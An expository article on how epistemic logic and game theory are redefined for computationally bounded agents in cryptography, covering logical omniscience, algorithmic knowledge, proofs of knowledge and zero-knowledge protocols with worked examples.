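# Knowledge and Equilibrium for Computationally Bounded Agents in Cryptography

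## Games and knowledge with limited computing power

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Epistemic logic is the formal study of what agents know, including what they know about one another's knowledge. Both fields traditionally assume that reasoners have unlimited computing power and immediately see every consequence of what they have observed. Cryptography, which keeps messages secret and dealings honest between people who do not trust each other, depends on real reasoners having limited computing power, because an eavesdropper with unlimited time could break nearly all the encryption on the internet. Since the 1980s, computer scientists, logicians and economists have been redefining knowledge, proof, promise and equilibrium for agents with limited computing power.

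*Lecture 15* (Barak, 2007), a set of notes on proofs, uses the example of 26781, which is not prime because it equals 113 times 237. Most people who see this number for the first time don't know that. Under the standard model of knowledge, however, they know it as soon as they see the number, and they also know that 237 is 3 times 79. The same holds for numbers of any size. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit challenge number, the product of two secret primes, and the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed it as unfactored on 1 December 2026. Under the standard model, anyone who has seen its digits knows both primes.

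### What an observer knows

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the standard textbook, traces the formal logic of knowledge to Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the early 1950s and to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The possible-worlds model, which grew out of this work, starts from the set of all states the world could be in. An agent sees only part of each state, called its local view, which consists of what the agent started with and what it has observed since. The agent knows a fact in a given state if the fact is true in every state where its local view is the same. *Relative Knowledge and Belief* (Fischer and Zuck, 1987) calls this implicit knowledge.

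Suppose Bob sees a sheet of paper with 26781 written on it, next to a cup with a coin underneath. Two states fit what he sees, one with the coin heads up and one with it tails up, so he does not know how the coin lies. The factors of 26781 are the same in both states, as they would be in any state, so he knows the factors.

This is the right notion for many purposes, though it sounds silly. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) wanted to make precise the way engineers talk about networks. Engineers say that once the sender has the acknowledgement, it "knows" that the packet arrived and can throw away its copy. Knowledge here means that the information has reached that point in the system. Fagin and colleagues ascribe knowledge to wires on the same grounds, even though wires can't do arithmetic.

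If Bob knows a fact, it holds in every state that looks the same to him, and so do all its logical consequences. Bob therefore knows all those consequences too, along with every theorem of mathematics, since theorems hold in all states. Logicians call this problem logical omniscience. Hintikka identified it in 1962, and logicians are still working on it. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) examines what happens to the problem when they model ignorance instead of knowledge.

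This result makes the possible-worlds model nearly unusable for cryptography. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The published key and the encrypted text together determine the message, since otherwise the holder of the private key could not reliably recover it. An eavesdropper who has both therefore knows the message in the possible-worlds sense, so in this model public-key encryption hides nothing. The model does give the right answer for the one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and used only once, because the encrypted text is compatible with every message of that length. It cannot represent a secret that the eavesdropper has enough information to determine but cannot compute. Fischer and Zuck illustrate this with factoring, and they distinguish implicit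 knowledge from a feasible kind, which requires an efficient algorithm that computes the answer from the agent's local view.

### Moves, strategies and equilibrium

The standard theory of games has the same idealization inside it. In the simplest kind of game each player picks a move, all at once, and the combination of moves determines a payoff for everybody. Katz, in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, a survey of the ground between the two fields, uses this example, where each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

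| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

One can read C as the cautious move and D as the daring one. Each player wants to play D when the other plays C, but if both play D, both get nothing.

A strategy is a player's full plan for choosing moves, and it may involve chance. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. That is, uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(s) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, s is the whole set of strategies and s₋ᵢ contains everyone else's strategies. In the table, one player daring while the other is cautious is an equilibrium because the daring player would drop from 3 to 2 by switching, and the cautious one from 1 to 0. Either player can be the daring one, so there are two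 such equilibria. In a third, each player tosses a fair coin to choose between C and D. Both moves earn 1.5 on average against a coin-tosser, so neither player gains by changing. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomize.

In a game that unfolds over time, an information set is a group of points that a player who is about to move cannot tell apart given what they have seen. This is the same idea as the local view. A strategy assigns a choice to each information set, and the definition does not limit how hard that choice can be to compute.

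Suppose Ann picks two primes of about 309 digits each and tells Bob their product. Bob wins a dollar from her if he names one of the primes. No two pairs of primes have the same product, so each product is a separate information set, and "name the smaller factor" is a legitimate strategy that always wins. Bob therefore gets the dollar in every Nash equilibrium of this game, although in practice he could not find a factor with today's published methods.

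### What an efficient player can compute

An obvious repair is to allow players only the strategies they could carry out, but saying which those are is harder than it sounds. No single number is hard to factor in any absolute sense, because for each one there is a very short program that prints the factors. The difficulty is in finding that program. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests that instead of asking whether someone can quickly answer one question, such as what the prime factors of 1591 are, we ask about the infinite family of questions it belongs to. A person who recognizes this as a factoring question and can answer it by a fast general method knows something that a person who has memorized "37 and 43" does not.

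Cryptographers also work with families: a scheme has one version for each value of a security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the key. Users can raise n to get more security. An algorithm runs in probabilistic polynomial time if it may toss coins and always finishes within a number of steps given by some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. A polynomially bounded agent is one whose strategy must be an algorithm of this kind.

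Polynomial time is a crude stand-in for "feasible". An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is useless, and Aaronson concedes that statements about large n become irrelevant if the constants in them are ridiculous. The definition is still useful because the gap between polynomials and faster-growing functions becomes so large. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of a 270-digit (896-bit) challenge number, which he had found in September with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the job took about 30 years of graphics-processor time, spread over as many as 2,048 processors. The work needed by the method he used, the general number field sieve, eventually outgrows every polynomial. Going from 896 bits to the 2,048 bits of RSA-2048 multiplies that work by an estimated 35 billion, while checking a proposed answer by long multiplication takes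 only about five times as much work as before.

An attacker with limited running time can still guess a key correctly by luck. Cryptographers therefore ask that an attacker's chance of success be negligible, meaning eventually smaller than one over any polynomial. Wang (2020) gives the usual definition in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, which is that for every k, the chance stays below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. Only the last column below is negligible.

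| n | 1/n² | 1/n¹⁰ | 2⁻ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 10⁻²⁰ | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 10⁻³⁰ | about 9 × 10⁻³⁰² |

At n = 10, the chance 2⁻ⁿ is far larger than 1/n¹⁰, but from n = 59 onward it is always smaller. With a higher power of n, 2⁻ⁿ would still eventually become smaller, but at a larger n.

The threshold for a negligible probability is defined using polynomials because attackers can repeat an attack. An attack that works with probability 1/n² will work at least once in n² attempts about 63 percent of the time, and a polynomial-time attacker can make that many attempts. No polynomial number of attempts makes a negligible chance noticeable. With n = 100, for example, an attack that works with probability 2⁻ⁿ has a chance of only about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ of succeeding in a million attempts.

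These two notions are enough to define when two things look alike to an observer with limited computing power. Two families of probability distributions, indexed by n, are computationally indistinguishable if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time test D that answers 0 or 1, the probability that D answers 1 differs between them by at most a negligible amount.

Two distributions can be computationally indistinguishable and still very different, as a pseudorandom generator shows. Suppose an algorithm stretches 100 truly random bits into 200 bits. It can output at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings of that length, a tiny fraction. An observer with unlimited time can try every 100-bit input, check whether any of them produces a given string, and so tell the generator's output from real randomness almost without error. At a billion billion tries a second, this search would take about 40,000 years.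 If the generator is good, no polynomially bounded test does noticeably better than guessing. In the possible-worlds model, two states count as the same for an agent only when its local view is identical in both. For a bounded agent, cryptographers also treat two states as the same when its views are computationally indistinguishable.

All of this needs a source of difficulty, and the most basic one is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. More exactly, a function f is one-way if every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm, given f(x) for a random input x of length n, has only a negligible chance of finding x or another input that produces the same value. The classic candidate is multiplying two random primes of equal length. The choice of inputs matters because many whole numbers have small factors that are easy to find, and half of them are even. Cryptographers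 can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. The evidence for them is a record of failed attacks, and in 2026 some attacks improved. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that attacks on 1,024-bit keys, an old size, had become cheaper, while 2,048-bit keys remained secure. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses. But the weaknesses existed before anyone found them, so "nobody can factor this number" means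 only that no method published by a certain date can do it.

### Comparing a protocol with a trusted party

Secure computation is a more ambitious goal than keeping a single message secret. Several people want to compute something from their private data and reveal nothing except the result. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol want to know the total of their salaries. If they had a friend whom all three trusted, each could privately tell the friend their salary, and the friend could announce the total.

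They can also compute the total of their salaries without the friend. All arithmetic wraps around at a million, as a clock does at twelve. Ann splits her salary of 50,000 into three pieces, chosen at random except that they must add up to 50,000. For example, 712,304, 95,511 and 242,185 make 1,050,000, which wraps to 50,000. She keeps one piece and privately gives one each to Bob and Carol, who do the same with their salaries. Each person then adds up the three pieces they hold and announces the sum. The three announced sums add up to the total.

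Ann learns nothing about Bob's salary beyond what the total reveals. She has seen one piece from Bob, one from Carol, and two announced sums. Given only the total, she could have made all of these up herself by choosing the two pieces and Bob's sum at random and setting Carol's sum to whatever makes the total come out right. The invented record has exactly the same distribution as the real one. Xiao (2009), in *On basing ZK ≠ BPP on the hardness of PAC learning*, states the general principle that a party learns nothing from an exchange if it could have produced an indistinguishable transcript by itself.

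The general definition of secure computation compares a real world, where the parties run the protocol, with an ideal world, where they give their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party that returns the outputs. The protocol is secure if, for every efficient attacker in the real world, there is an efficient attacker in the ideal world such that the joint outputs of the attacker and the other parties are computationally indistinguishable between the two worlds. The definition therefore allows anything an attacker could also do in the ideal world. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol compute the total of their salaries, Ann and Bob can together subtract their own salaries from the total to find Carol's. Bob can also lie about his salary. Neither counts against the protocol, because both are possible in the ideal world.

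The salary protocol hides each colleague's salary from any other single colleague, even one with unlimited computing power. Two people on their own cannot achieve this for most computations, so their privacy has to depend on something like a one-way function.

If Carol announces her sum last, she has already heard the other two and can work out the total. She can then announce a false sum and be the only one with the right answer. In the ideal world the friend tells everyone the same total, so the protocol fails the test when a participant cheats. Cryptographers have traditionally set aside whether Carol would do this by dividing people into the honest, who follow instructions whatever their interests, and the malicious, who may do anything. Katz describes the game theorist's alternative, in which everyone pursues their own interests. A protocol then doesn't have to withstand sabotage that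 doesn't benefit the saboteur, but it can't rely on people being honest against their own interests, so judging it requires knowing whether Carol wants to be the only one who knows the total. Game theorists need protocols too, because many of their best results require a trusted go-between. A protocol that replaces the go-between has to keep secrets from the players themselves, which in many cases is possible only if there are things the players cannot compute.

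Combining game theory with cryptography takes more than adding a time limit to the old definitions. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Equilibria* that a player loses nothing by also trying to break the cryptography, and has a tiny chance of gaining. Nash equilibrium allows no gain from deviating, however small, so the honest strategy fails even when the chance of success is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Computational Nash equilibrium avoids this problem by ignoring negligible gains.

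## Knowing a fact and being able to compute it

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, a conversation in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that something is true. Cryptographers described these conversations by what the prover knows, what the verifier comes to know, and what the verifier still doesn't know at the end. These descriptions make no sense if "knows" refers to implicit knowledge, so Fischer and Zuck set out to replace that notion.

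Their example uses square roots in arithmetic that wraps around at a number n, or "modulo n". The square of 12 is 144, which wraps to 4 modulo 35, so 12 is a square root of 4. The other roots are 2, 23 and 33. When n is the product of two different odd primes, every square that shares no prime factor with n has exactly four roots.

Someone who knows the two primes can find a root easily. For anyone else the task is as hard as factoring n, as Tompa explains in *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge*. Suppose you had a fast root-finding program, picked a random t, and gave the program only t² modulo n. The program gets no information about which of the four roots you picked, so about half the time it returns a root s that is neither t nor −t. In that case n divides (s − t)(s + t) but neither factor alone, so the greatest common divisor of s + t and n is one of the primes. For example,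 33 and 23 are both roots of 4 modulo 35. Their sum is 56, and the greatest common divisor of 56 and 35 is 7.

### Where implicit knowledge fails

Suppose Ann wants to convince Bob that she knows a root of y modulo n, and nobody else knows the prime factors of n. Under implicit knowledge she has nothing to prove, because y and n determine the roots, so Bob already knows them. The same problem arises with factoring. Fischer and Zuck add four more difficulties.

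Logics of knowledge deal with facts, which are true or false, but Ann claims to know a value, and any of four values will do. Treating a value as a list of facts about its binary digits doesn't help, because digits taken from different roots may not form a root. For example, 33 is 100001 in binary and 2 is 000010, but the first digit of 33 followed by the rest of 2 gives 100010, or 34, which is not a root of 4. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, since someone who has each of 1,000 digits right with 99 percent confidence has only about one chance in 23,000 of having the whole number right, if the errors are independent.

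Ann may also know a root that she could never have found. She can easily get one by picking a number at random and squaring it, which gives a y whose root she already has. Fischer and Zuck call this accidental knowledge, and they suspect that a prover in such a proof may have only this kind of knowledge.

Bob's conclusions are also only probable. He doesn't implicitly know a fact that holds in only 99 percent of the states that fit what he has seen. Fischer and Zuck therefore add a notion of belief with a degree of confidence. In their example, an oil detector that is right in 90 percent of places is used in a yard where 1 percent of places have oil. When it reports oil, the chance of finding some is only one in twelve, so the owner's confidence that the spot is dry drops from 99 percent to 92. By contrast, an agent who forgets nothing never loses implicit knowledge of a fixed fact as evidence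 comes in.

Finally, Bob doesn't know what program Ann is running. If she is cheating, she could run any program, and nobody can put realistic probabilities on the programs that cheats might choose. Bob's conclusions therefore have to hold for every program she might run.

### Knowledge relative to an algorithm

Fischer and Zuck define knowledge relative to an efficient algorithm M whose only input is the agent's local view. Let f assign to each state a set of correct answers, such as the roots of y modulo n. M is a knowledge generator for f if in every state it outputs either a correct answer or "?", meaning "I don't know". An agent knows f in a given state relative to M if M is a knowledge generator for f and outputs something other than "?" in that state. For a plain fact, M outputs "true" or "?", and it outputs "true" only when the fact holds.

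Whatever an agent knows relative to M, it also knows implicitly. M's only input is the agent's view, so if M outputs 12 in one state, it outputs 12 in every state where the agent has the same view. M is never wrong, so 12 is a correct answer in all those states, which is what implicit knowledge requires. The reverse does not hold. For example, everyone who has seen a large n implicitly knows its prime factors, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm that finds them.

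Yoram Moses had proposed a stricter notion, resource-bounded knowledge, in 1987. According to Fischer and Zuck, who describe it as a notion of feasible knowledge, it requires implicit knowledge and also an efficient algorithm that can decide, in every state and from the agent's view alone, whether the agent implicitly knows the fact. The algorithm may not answer "?".

Three cases show how the definitions differ. Bob has seen n, the product of two large secret primes, and y, which has a square root modulo n. In the last row, M tests whether each number Bob holds divides n or has y as its square modulo n. Moses's definition covers only facts, so the questions in his row are whether Bob knows that n has a prime factor ending in 7 (assuming it has one) and whether Bob knows that y has a square root modulo n.

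| | The factors of n | A root of y, when Bob holds none | A root of y, when Bob happens to hold one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Implicit knowledge** | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| **Moses's feasible knowledge** | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| **Knowledge relative to M** | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Knows |

The entries for Moses are based on cryptographers' belief that no efficient algorithm can answer these questions for every n and y. This explains the odd entry in the last column. Bob can square the number he holds and see that the result is y, but under Moses's version his knowledge doesn't count, because no efficient algorithm could answer the question in the states where he holds nothing useful. Fischer and Zuck think Moses's version is reasonable for designing networks in which each machine acts on what it knows, since such a machine must always be able to tell whether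 it knows. They find it too strict for proofs.

When M may toss coins, an agent knows f with confidence α if M, run on the agent's view, gives an answer other than "?" with probability at least α. In the standard model, an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, a property called positive introspection. But suppose α is 0.9, and the chance that M answers is either exactly 0.9 or smaller by 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Bob can run M repeatedly and count the answers, but he would need around 10⁵⁹ runs to tell the two cases apart. So he may know a root with confidence 0.9 and have no feasible way to find out that he does. Fischer and Zuck accept this because they use the logic to reason about agents with limited resources, and the person doing the reasoning need not have those limits.

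### Having an algorithm

A bigger problem is that the definition leaves the choice of M open. For every number, there is a short program that prints its factors and prints "?" for all other numbers, and this program counts as a knowledge generator. Relative to the program for RSA-2048, everyone who has seen RSA-2048 knows its factors, even though nobody has the program.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi point out in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that, for any yes-or-no question, one of two trivial programs, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", gives the right answer. Bob can run both, but he doesn't have an algorithm for the question unless he knows which one to use.

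Their solution is to put the algorithm in the agent's local state, along with the agent's data. The algorithm outputs "Yes", "No" or "?" for a given fact, and the agent has algorithmic knowledge of the fact if the output is "Yes". The algorithm is sound if its definite answers are always right, and complete if it always gives a definite answer. An algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound but useless. If the algorithm is both sound and complete, algorithmic and implicit knowledge coincide. If it isn't sound, a "Yes" may be wrong, so the agent has only a belief.

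Under this definition, Bob knows the factors of RSA-2048 only if his state includes a program that produces them, and having a program with the factors written into it amounts to having the factors. Halpern, Moses and Vardi also use the split between algorithm and data to distinguish knowing how from knowing that. An expert and a novice at blackjack who have seen the same cards have the same data but different algorithms. The line between algorithm and data isn't always clear, since one can treat a cryptographic key as either data or part of the decryption procedure.

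Logicians never settled on a single definition of knowledge for computationally bounded agents. In *Knowledge and Security*, Pucella (2013) judged that epistemic logic had done better at defining security properties than at checking them in practice. He concluded that further progress would need a deeper understanding of knowledge with limited resources.

### Proving that one knows

Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, extended Moses's approach to interactive proofs with a notion called practical knowledge. It suits verifiers who toss coins and have a small chance of reaching the wrong conclusion, and it covers knowing how to compute something, such as a factorization, as well as knowing facts. They proved that if the prover is also limited to probabilistic polynomial time, any nontrivial proof must be about what the prover knows. If Ann has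 no more computing power than Bob, she can show him something new only if she has information he lacks, because otherwise he could play her part of the conversation himself. *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (2009) took up a question about zero knowledge that the 1988 paper left open.

She holds a witness, a piece of data that proves a statement and that others can check quickly. For example, a root of y is a witness that y has a root. Proving that a witness exists and proving that one knows it can be very different tasks. *Digital Signatures from Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (Sidney, 1995) shows this with a function h that is easy to compute, hard to reverse, and maps the strings of each length one-to-one onto themselves. Every string x is then h(w) for some w, so the existence of w needs no proof, but a claim to know w is substantial because h is hard to reverse.

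*Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, by Feige, Fiat and Shamir, builds an identification scheme on this difference. Ann publishes y, keeps a square root of y secret, and proves who she is by proving that she knows a root. This works only if provers have limited computing power. A prover with unlimited power could compute a root of any square, so proving that it knew one would add nothing to proving that one existed.

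Tompa describes another use, in a method that Michael Rabin and Manuel Blum devised for tossing a coin by telephone. A boss picks two large primes and tells an employee their product N. The employee picks a random t and sends t² modulo N. The boss can take square roots modulo N because he knows the primes, and he sends back one of the four roots at random. Half the time this is t or −t, so the employee learns nothing and the boss wins. Otherwise the employee can use the root to factor N, and wins by doing so.

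Michael Fischer noticed that the employee might send a number whose root they don't know, chosen so that any root of it would reveal the factors. No one had found such a number or ruled one out. To prevent this, the employee first proves to the boss that they already know a root of the number they sent.

### Two answers to one message

Ann can prove that she knows a root x of y modulo n, without sending x, as follows.

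1. Ann picks a random number z and sends u = z².
2. Bob tosses a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1.
3. If Bob sent 0, Ann replies with z. If he sent 1, she replies with zx.
4. Bob squares the reply. He should get u if he sent 0, and uy if he sent 1.

Suppose n = 35, y = 11 and x = 9, and Ann picks z = 3, so u = 9. If Bob sends 0, she replies 3, whose square is 9. If he sends 1, she replies 27. Both 27² = 729 and 9 × 11 = 99 leave a remainder of 29 when divided by 35.

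Anyone who can give both correct replies to the same u can compute a root of y. The square of the second reply is uy and the square of the first is u, so the second reply divided by the first is a number whose square is y. Here 27 divided by 3 is 9, which is Ann's secret. This works no matter how the prover got the replies. Somebody who can't compute a root must therefore fail on at least one of Bob's two possible messages, so Bob catches them at least half the time. A cheat who guesses Bob's coin in advance can be caught only half the time. If the guess is 1, the cheat picks any w and sends u = w²/y, so that w is a correct reply. The chance of surviving 40 rounds this way is about one in a trillion.

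An extractor is an efficient algorithm that gets two replies to the same u, which Bob never does. It runs the prover until the prover sends u, obtains a reply to 0, restores the prover to its state just after sending u, and obtains a reply to 1. Cryptographers call this rewinding. They call a protocol a proof of knowledge if an extractor can get a witness out of every prover that convinces the verifier noticeably more often than luck allows. Rewinding is a tool for analyzing the protocol, because Bob can't rewind Ann in a live conversation. He might be able to if she were an AI agent whose saved state he could restore.

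In a single round, a program can succeed half the time by luck. Suppose some program convinces Bob 60 percent of the time. Even if it always has at least one correct reply ready, it must have both ready for at least a fifth of its opening messages to succeed that often. An extractor that repeatedly restarts the program with fresh coin tosses therefore needs at most five attempts on average. As the success rate falls toward one half, this bound grows without limit.

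Fischer and Zuck's extractor starts from the prover's view after t rounds. That view contains the prover's coin tosses and all of Bob's messages, which is enough to replay the whole conversation. For each round, the extractor replays the conversation up to that round, changes Bob's message, and checks whether the prover's new reply is also correct. If it ever is, the extractor computes a root. Otherwise, it outputs "?".

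With the prover's coin tosses fixed, Bob could send any of 2ᵗ sequences of messages. If the prover would answer two of them correctly, the extractor succeeds after either one, because the prover has correct replies to both 0 and 1 at the round where they first differ. The extractor fails after an accepted proof only when the prover would answer exactly one sequence correctly and Bob sends that one, which has probability at most 2⁻ᵗ.

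This extractor takes the prover's view as input and never outputs a wrong root, so it is a knowledge generator as defined above. Fischer and Zuck use it to derive a theorem that combines belief and knowledge. After t successful rounds, Bob believes with confidence 1 − δ that Ann knows a root with confidence 1 − ε, where δ = 1/(2ᵗε). Bob can choose ε. With 40 rounds, an ε of about one in a million gives a δ of about one in a million, and an ε of one in a thousand gives a δ of about one in a billion. Bob believes Ann if every round succeeds, whatever program she is running. Only the extractor has to fit her program, and Bob never runs the extractor.

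The proof bounds how often Bob's rule goes wrong over many conversations, like a significance level in statistics. It doesn't give the probability that Ann knows a root once Bob has accepted. If he talks only to cheats, he will reject nearly all of them, but he will be wrong every time he accepts.

The same method extends to factoring. Tompa imagines an associate who claims to know the prime factors of a 500-digit number N. Taking square roots modulo N is as hard as factoring N, so the associate only has to show that he can take them. The verifier squares a random number modulo N and sends the result, and the associate proves that he knows a square root of it. But a dishonest verifier could send some other number and learn from the proof that it has a square root. So the verifier first has to prove to the associate that he already knows one.

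### Whether the prover really knows

Feige, Fiat and Shamir called the notion of knowledge "very fuzzy", and Fischer and Zuck remark that their formal definition does not explicitly refer to knowledge. It refers only to provers, verifiers and extractors. Tompa gives the usual interpretation, that the prover "knows" a root if it could compute one efficiently. Extraction is then good evidence of knowledge, since the prover could in principle run the extractor on itself.

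But an extractor could compute a root that the prover himself may not know how to compute. Suppose Carol knows a root x and fills a notebook with pairs of numbers, a random z on the left and zx on the right. She gives it to Dan and tells him to send Bob the square of a left-hand number, then reply with that number if Bob sends 0 and the number to its right if Bob sends 1. Dan will convince Bob every time, though he has never seen x and may not realize that he can get it by dividing any right-hand number by the one to its left. Relative to the extractor, Dan knows a root. By the standard of Halpern, Moses and Vardi, he doesn't until the dividing procedure is part of his state. The extractor standard therefore keeps a limited form of logical omniscience, since it credits Dan with everything an efficient algorithm could work out from what he has.

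Pass (2006), in *A precise computational approach to knowledge*, objects that the usual cryptographic account of what a player learns is too generous in the same way, because it measures knowledge by the player's potential computing power. He proposes measuring it by the computation the player has actually performed. For identification, Dan's case makes little practical difference, because anyone who has the notebook can compute the secret with one division. It would matter if Bob were relying on Dan to use x for something else.

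The result also depends on who counts as the prover. Suppose Dan has no notebook, but has Carol on another telephone line. He passes her messages to Bob and Bob's coin tosses to her. Bob accepts, although Dan couldn't compute a root from what he hears. The theorem still holds, because an extractor that could rewind Dan and Carol together would get the root. Rewinding Dan alone fails, because Carol won't reply twice to the same u. Bob can conclude only that somebody at the other end, perhaps not the person he is talking to, can compute a root.

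## Zero-knowledge proofs: learning that a statement is true and nothing else

Fischer and Zuck's theorem is about what Bob comes to believe about Ann, but Ann also worries about what else Bob learns from the conversation. She could convince him that 26781 is not prime by writing down 113 × 237, but he would then also learn the factors. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted proofs that don't reveal this kind of extra information. In a zero-knowledge proof, as Vadhan (2007) explains in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

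Jaramillo (2021), in *Epistemic Logics for Cryptographic Protocols and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, gives an example that needs no mathematics. Bob is color-blind, and Ann wants to convince him that two otherwise identical balls have different colors. He shows her one ball, puts both behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, shows her the ball that is now in the same hand, and asks whether he swapped. If the balls looked the same to Ann too, she could only guess, and she would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. If they differ, she is always right. Bob learns only that the colors differ, because he already knew the correct answer to each question.

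Bob could learn more by cheating. Suppose he shows Ann a ball, drops both balls into a bag, pulls one out without knowing which it is, and asks his question. From Ann's answer, he learns something he could not have worked out himself. A definition of zero knowledge therefore has to cover verifiers who depart from their instructions.

### The definition

An interactive proof is defined for a set L of true statements, such as all true statements of the form "these two graphs have the same shape". Completeness means that if a statement x is in L and the prover and verifier both follow their instructions, the verifier accepts except with negligible probability. Soundness means that if x is not in L, the verifier rejects except with negligible probability, whatever the prover does. Katz's *ZK Proofs* distinguishes proofs, which are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, from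 arguments, which are sound only against efficient provers.

Zero knowledge protects the prover, whereas completeness and soundness serve the verifier. A proof is zero knowledge if for every efficient verifier program V\* there is an efficient simulator that, given a statement x in L, produces a record computationally indistinguishable from the record of V\*'s coin tosses and the prover's messages in a real interaction about x. The simulator may run V\* any number of times, as long as the simulator's average running time is polynomial.

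The salary protocol passes the same kind of test, because Ann could have made up everything she received. For the honest Bob with the two balls, the simulator writes down his swaps and the matching answers. This doesn't work for the Bob with the bag, because he can't tell which ball he drew.

### Two graphs with the same shape

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. Two graphs G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic if relabeling the vertices of G₀ can turn it into G₁. Anyone can quickly check a proposed relabeling, but finding one may be hard when the graphs are large. Suppose Ann knows a relabeling f that turns G₀ into G₁. She can use the following protocol, which Wang describes, to convince Bob that the graphs are isomorphic.

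1. Ann picks a random relabeling h, applies it to G₁, and sends Bob the resulting graph H.
2. Bob tosses a coin and sends the result b, which is 0 or 1.
3. If b is 1, Ann sends h, which turns G₁ into H. If b is 0, she sends the relabeling "first f, then h", which turns G₀ into H.
4. Bob checks that her relabeling turns G_b into H, and rejects if it doesn't.

They do this n times, with a new h each time, and Bob accepts if every check succeeds. For example, let G₀ have edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and let G₁ have edges 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. The table shows where each relabeling sends each vertex.

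| Relabeling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, from G₀ to G₁ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| h, from G₁ to H | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| First f, then h, from G₀ to H | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

H then has the edges 3–2, 2–1 and 1–4. If Bob sends 0, he gets the last row and can check that it turns 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 into those three edges.

If G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic, no graph H is a relabeling of both, so at least one of Bob's two messages has no correct reply. A cheating prover therefore passes n rounds with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a billion for 30 rounds. More computing power doesn't help the prover, because there is no correct reply to find.

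As in the square-root protocol, anyone who saw both replies to the same H could combine them to get f. A single reply is harmless because both h and "first f, then h" are random. The simulator uses this randomness. It doesn't know f, so it guesses Bob's message in advance.

1. The simulator tosses a coin b′, picks a random relabeling σ, and lets H be σ applied to G₀ if b′ is 0 or to G₁ if b′ is 1.
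2. It gives H to Bob's program and reads off the program's message b.
3. If b equals b′, it writes down H, b and σ as the record of this round. Otherwise it restores Bob's program to its state before it received H and starts the round again.

Since the graphs are isomorphic, a random relabeling of G₀ has the same distribution as a random relabeling of G₁. H therefore carries no information about b′, and the guess is right half the time, no matter how Bob's program chooses its message. The simulator needs two tries per round on average, or 60 for 30 rounds. Its record has the same distribution as a real one, so even an observer with unlimited time could not tell them apart. Cryptographers call this perfect zero knowledge.

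The rounds have to come one after another for this to work. If Ann sent all 30 graphs together and Bob replied with 30 coin tosses, the simulator would have to guess all 30 tosses correctly at once, which would take about a billion tries on average.

The possible-worlds model can't explain what the graph protocol hides, because G₀ and G₁ determine every relabeling that turns one into the other. Pucella concludes that simulators give confidentiality a different epistemic foundation tied to computation.

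In 1986, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that if one-way functions exist, every statement that has a short, efficiently checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. Their method uses cryptographic commitments, so the simulator's records are only computationally indistinguishable from real ones. One-way functions are also close to necessary. Hirahara and Nanashima showed in 2024 that if some problems with efficiently checkable solutions are hard in the worst case, and all problems with such solutions have zero-knowledge proofs with negligible errors, then one-way functions exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of result to certain protocols with much larger errors.

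### Whether Bob can convince anyone else

Bob learns only that G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic. The definition permits him to learn this because it requires the simulator to work only for true statements. Feige and colleagues count it as one bit of information. They say that proofs of knowledge, such as their identification scheme, reveal no information, because everybody already knows that Ann's published y has a root. They are right that Bob learns nothing about y, but he does learn that Ann knows a root.

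Suppose Bob now shows Carol his record of the 30 rounds. She has no reason to believe him, since he could have produced the same record with the simulator. He could even have done it for two graphs that are not isomorphic. For each round, he would toss a coin, relabel the graph it picked, and then pretend that the relabeled graph came before the toss. Every check in the record would succeed.

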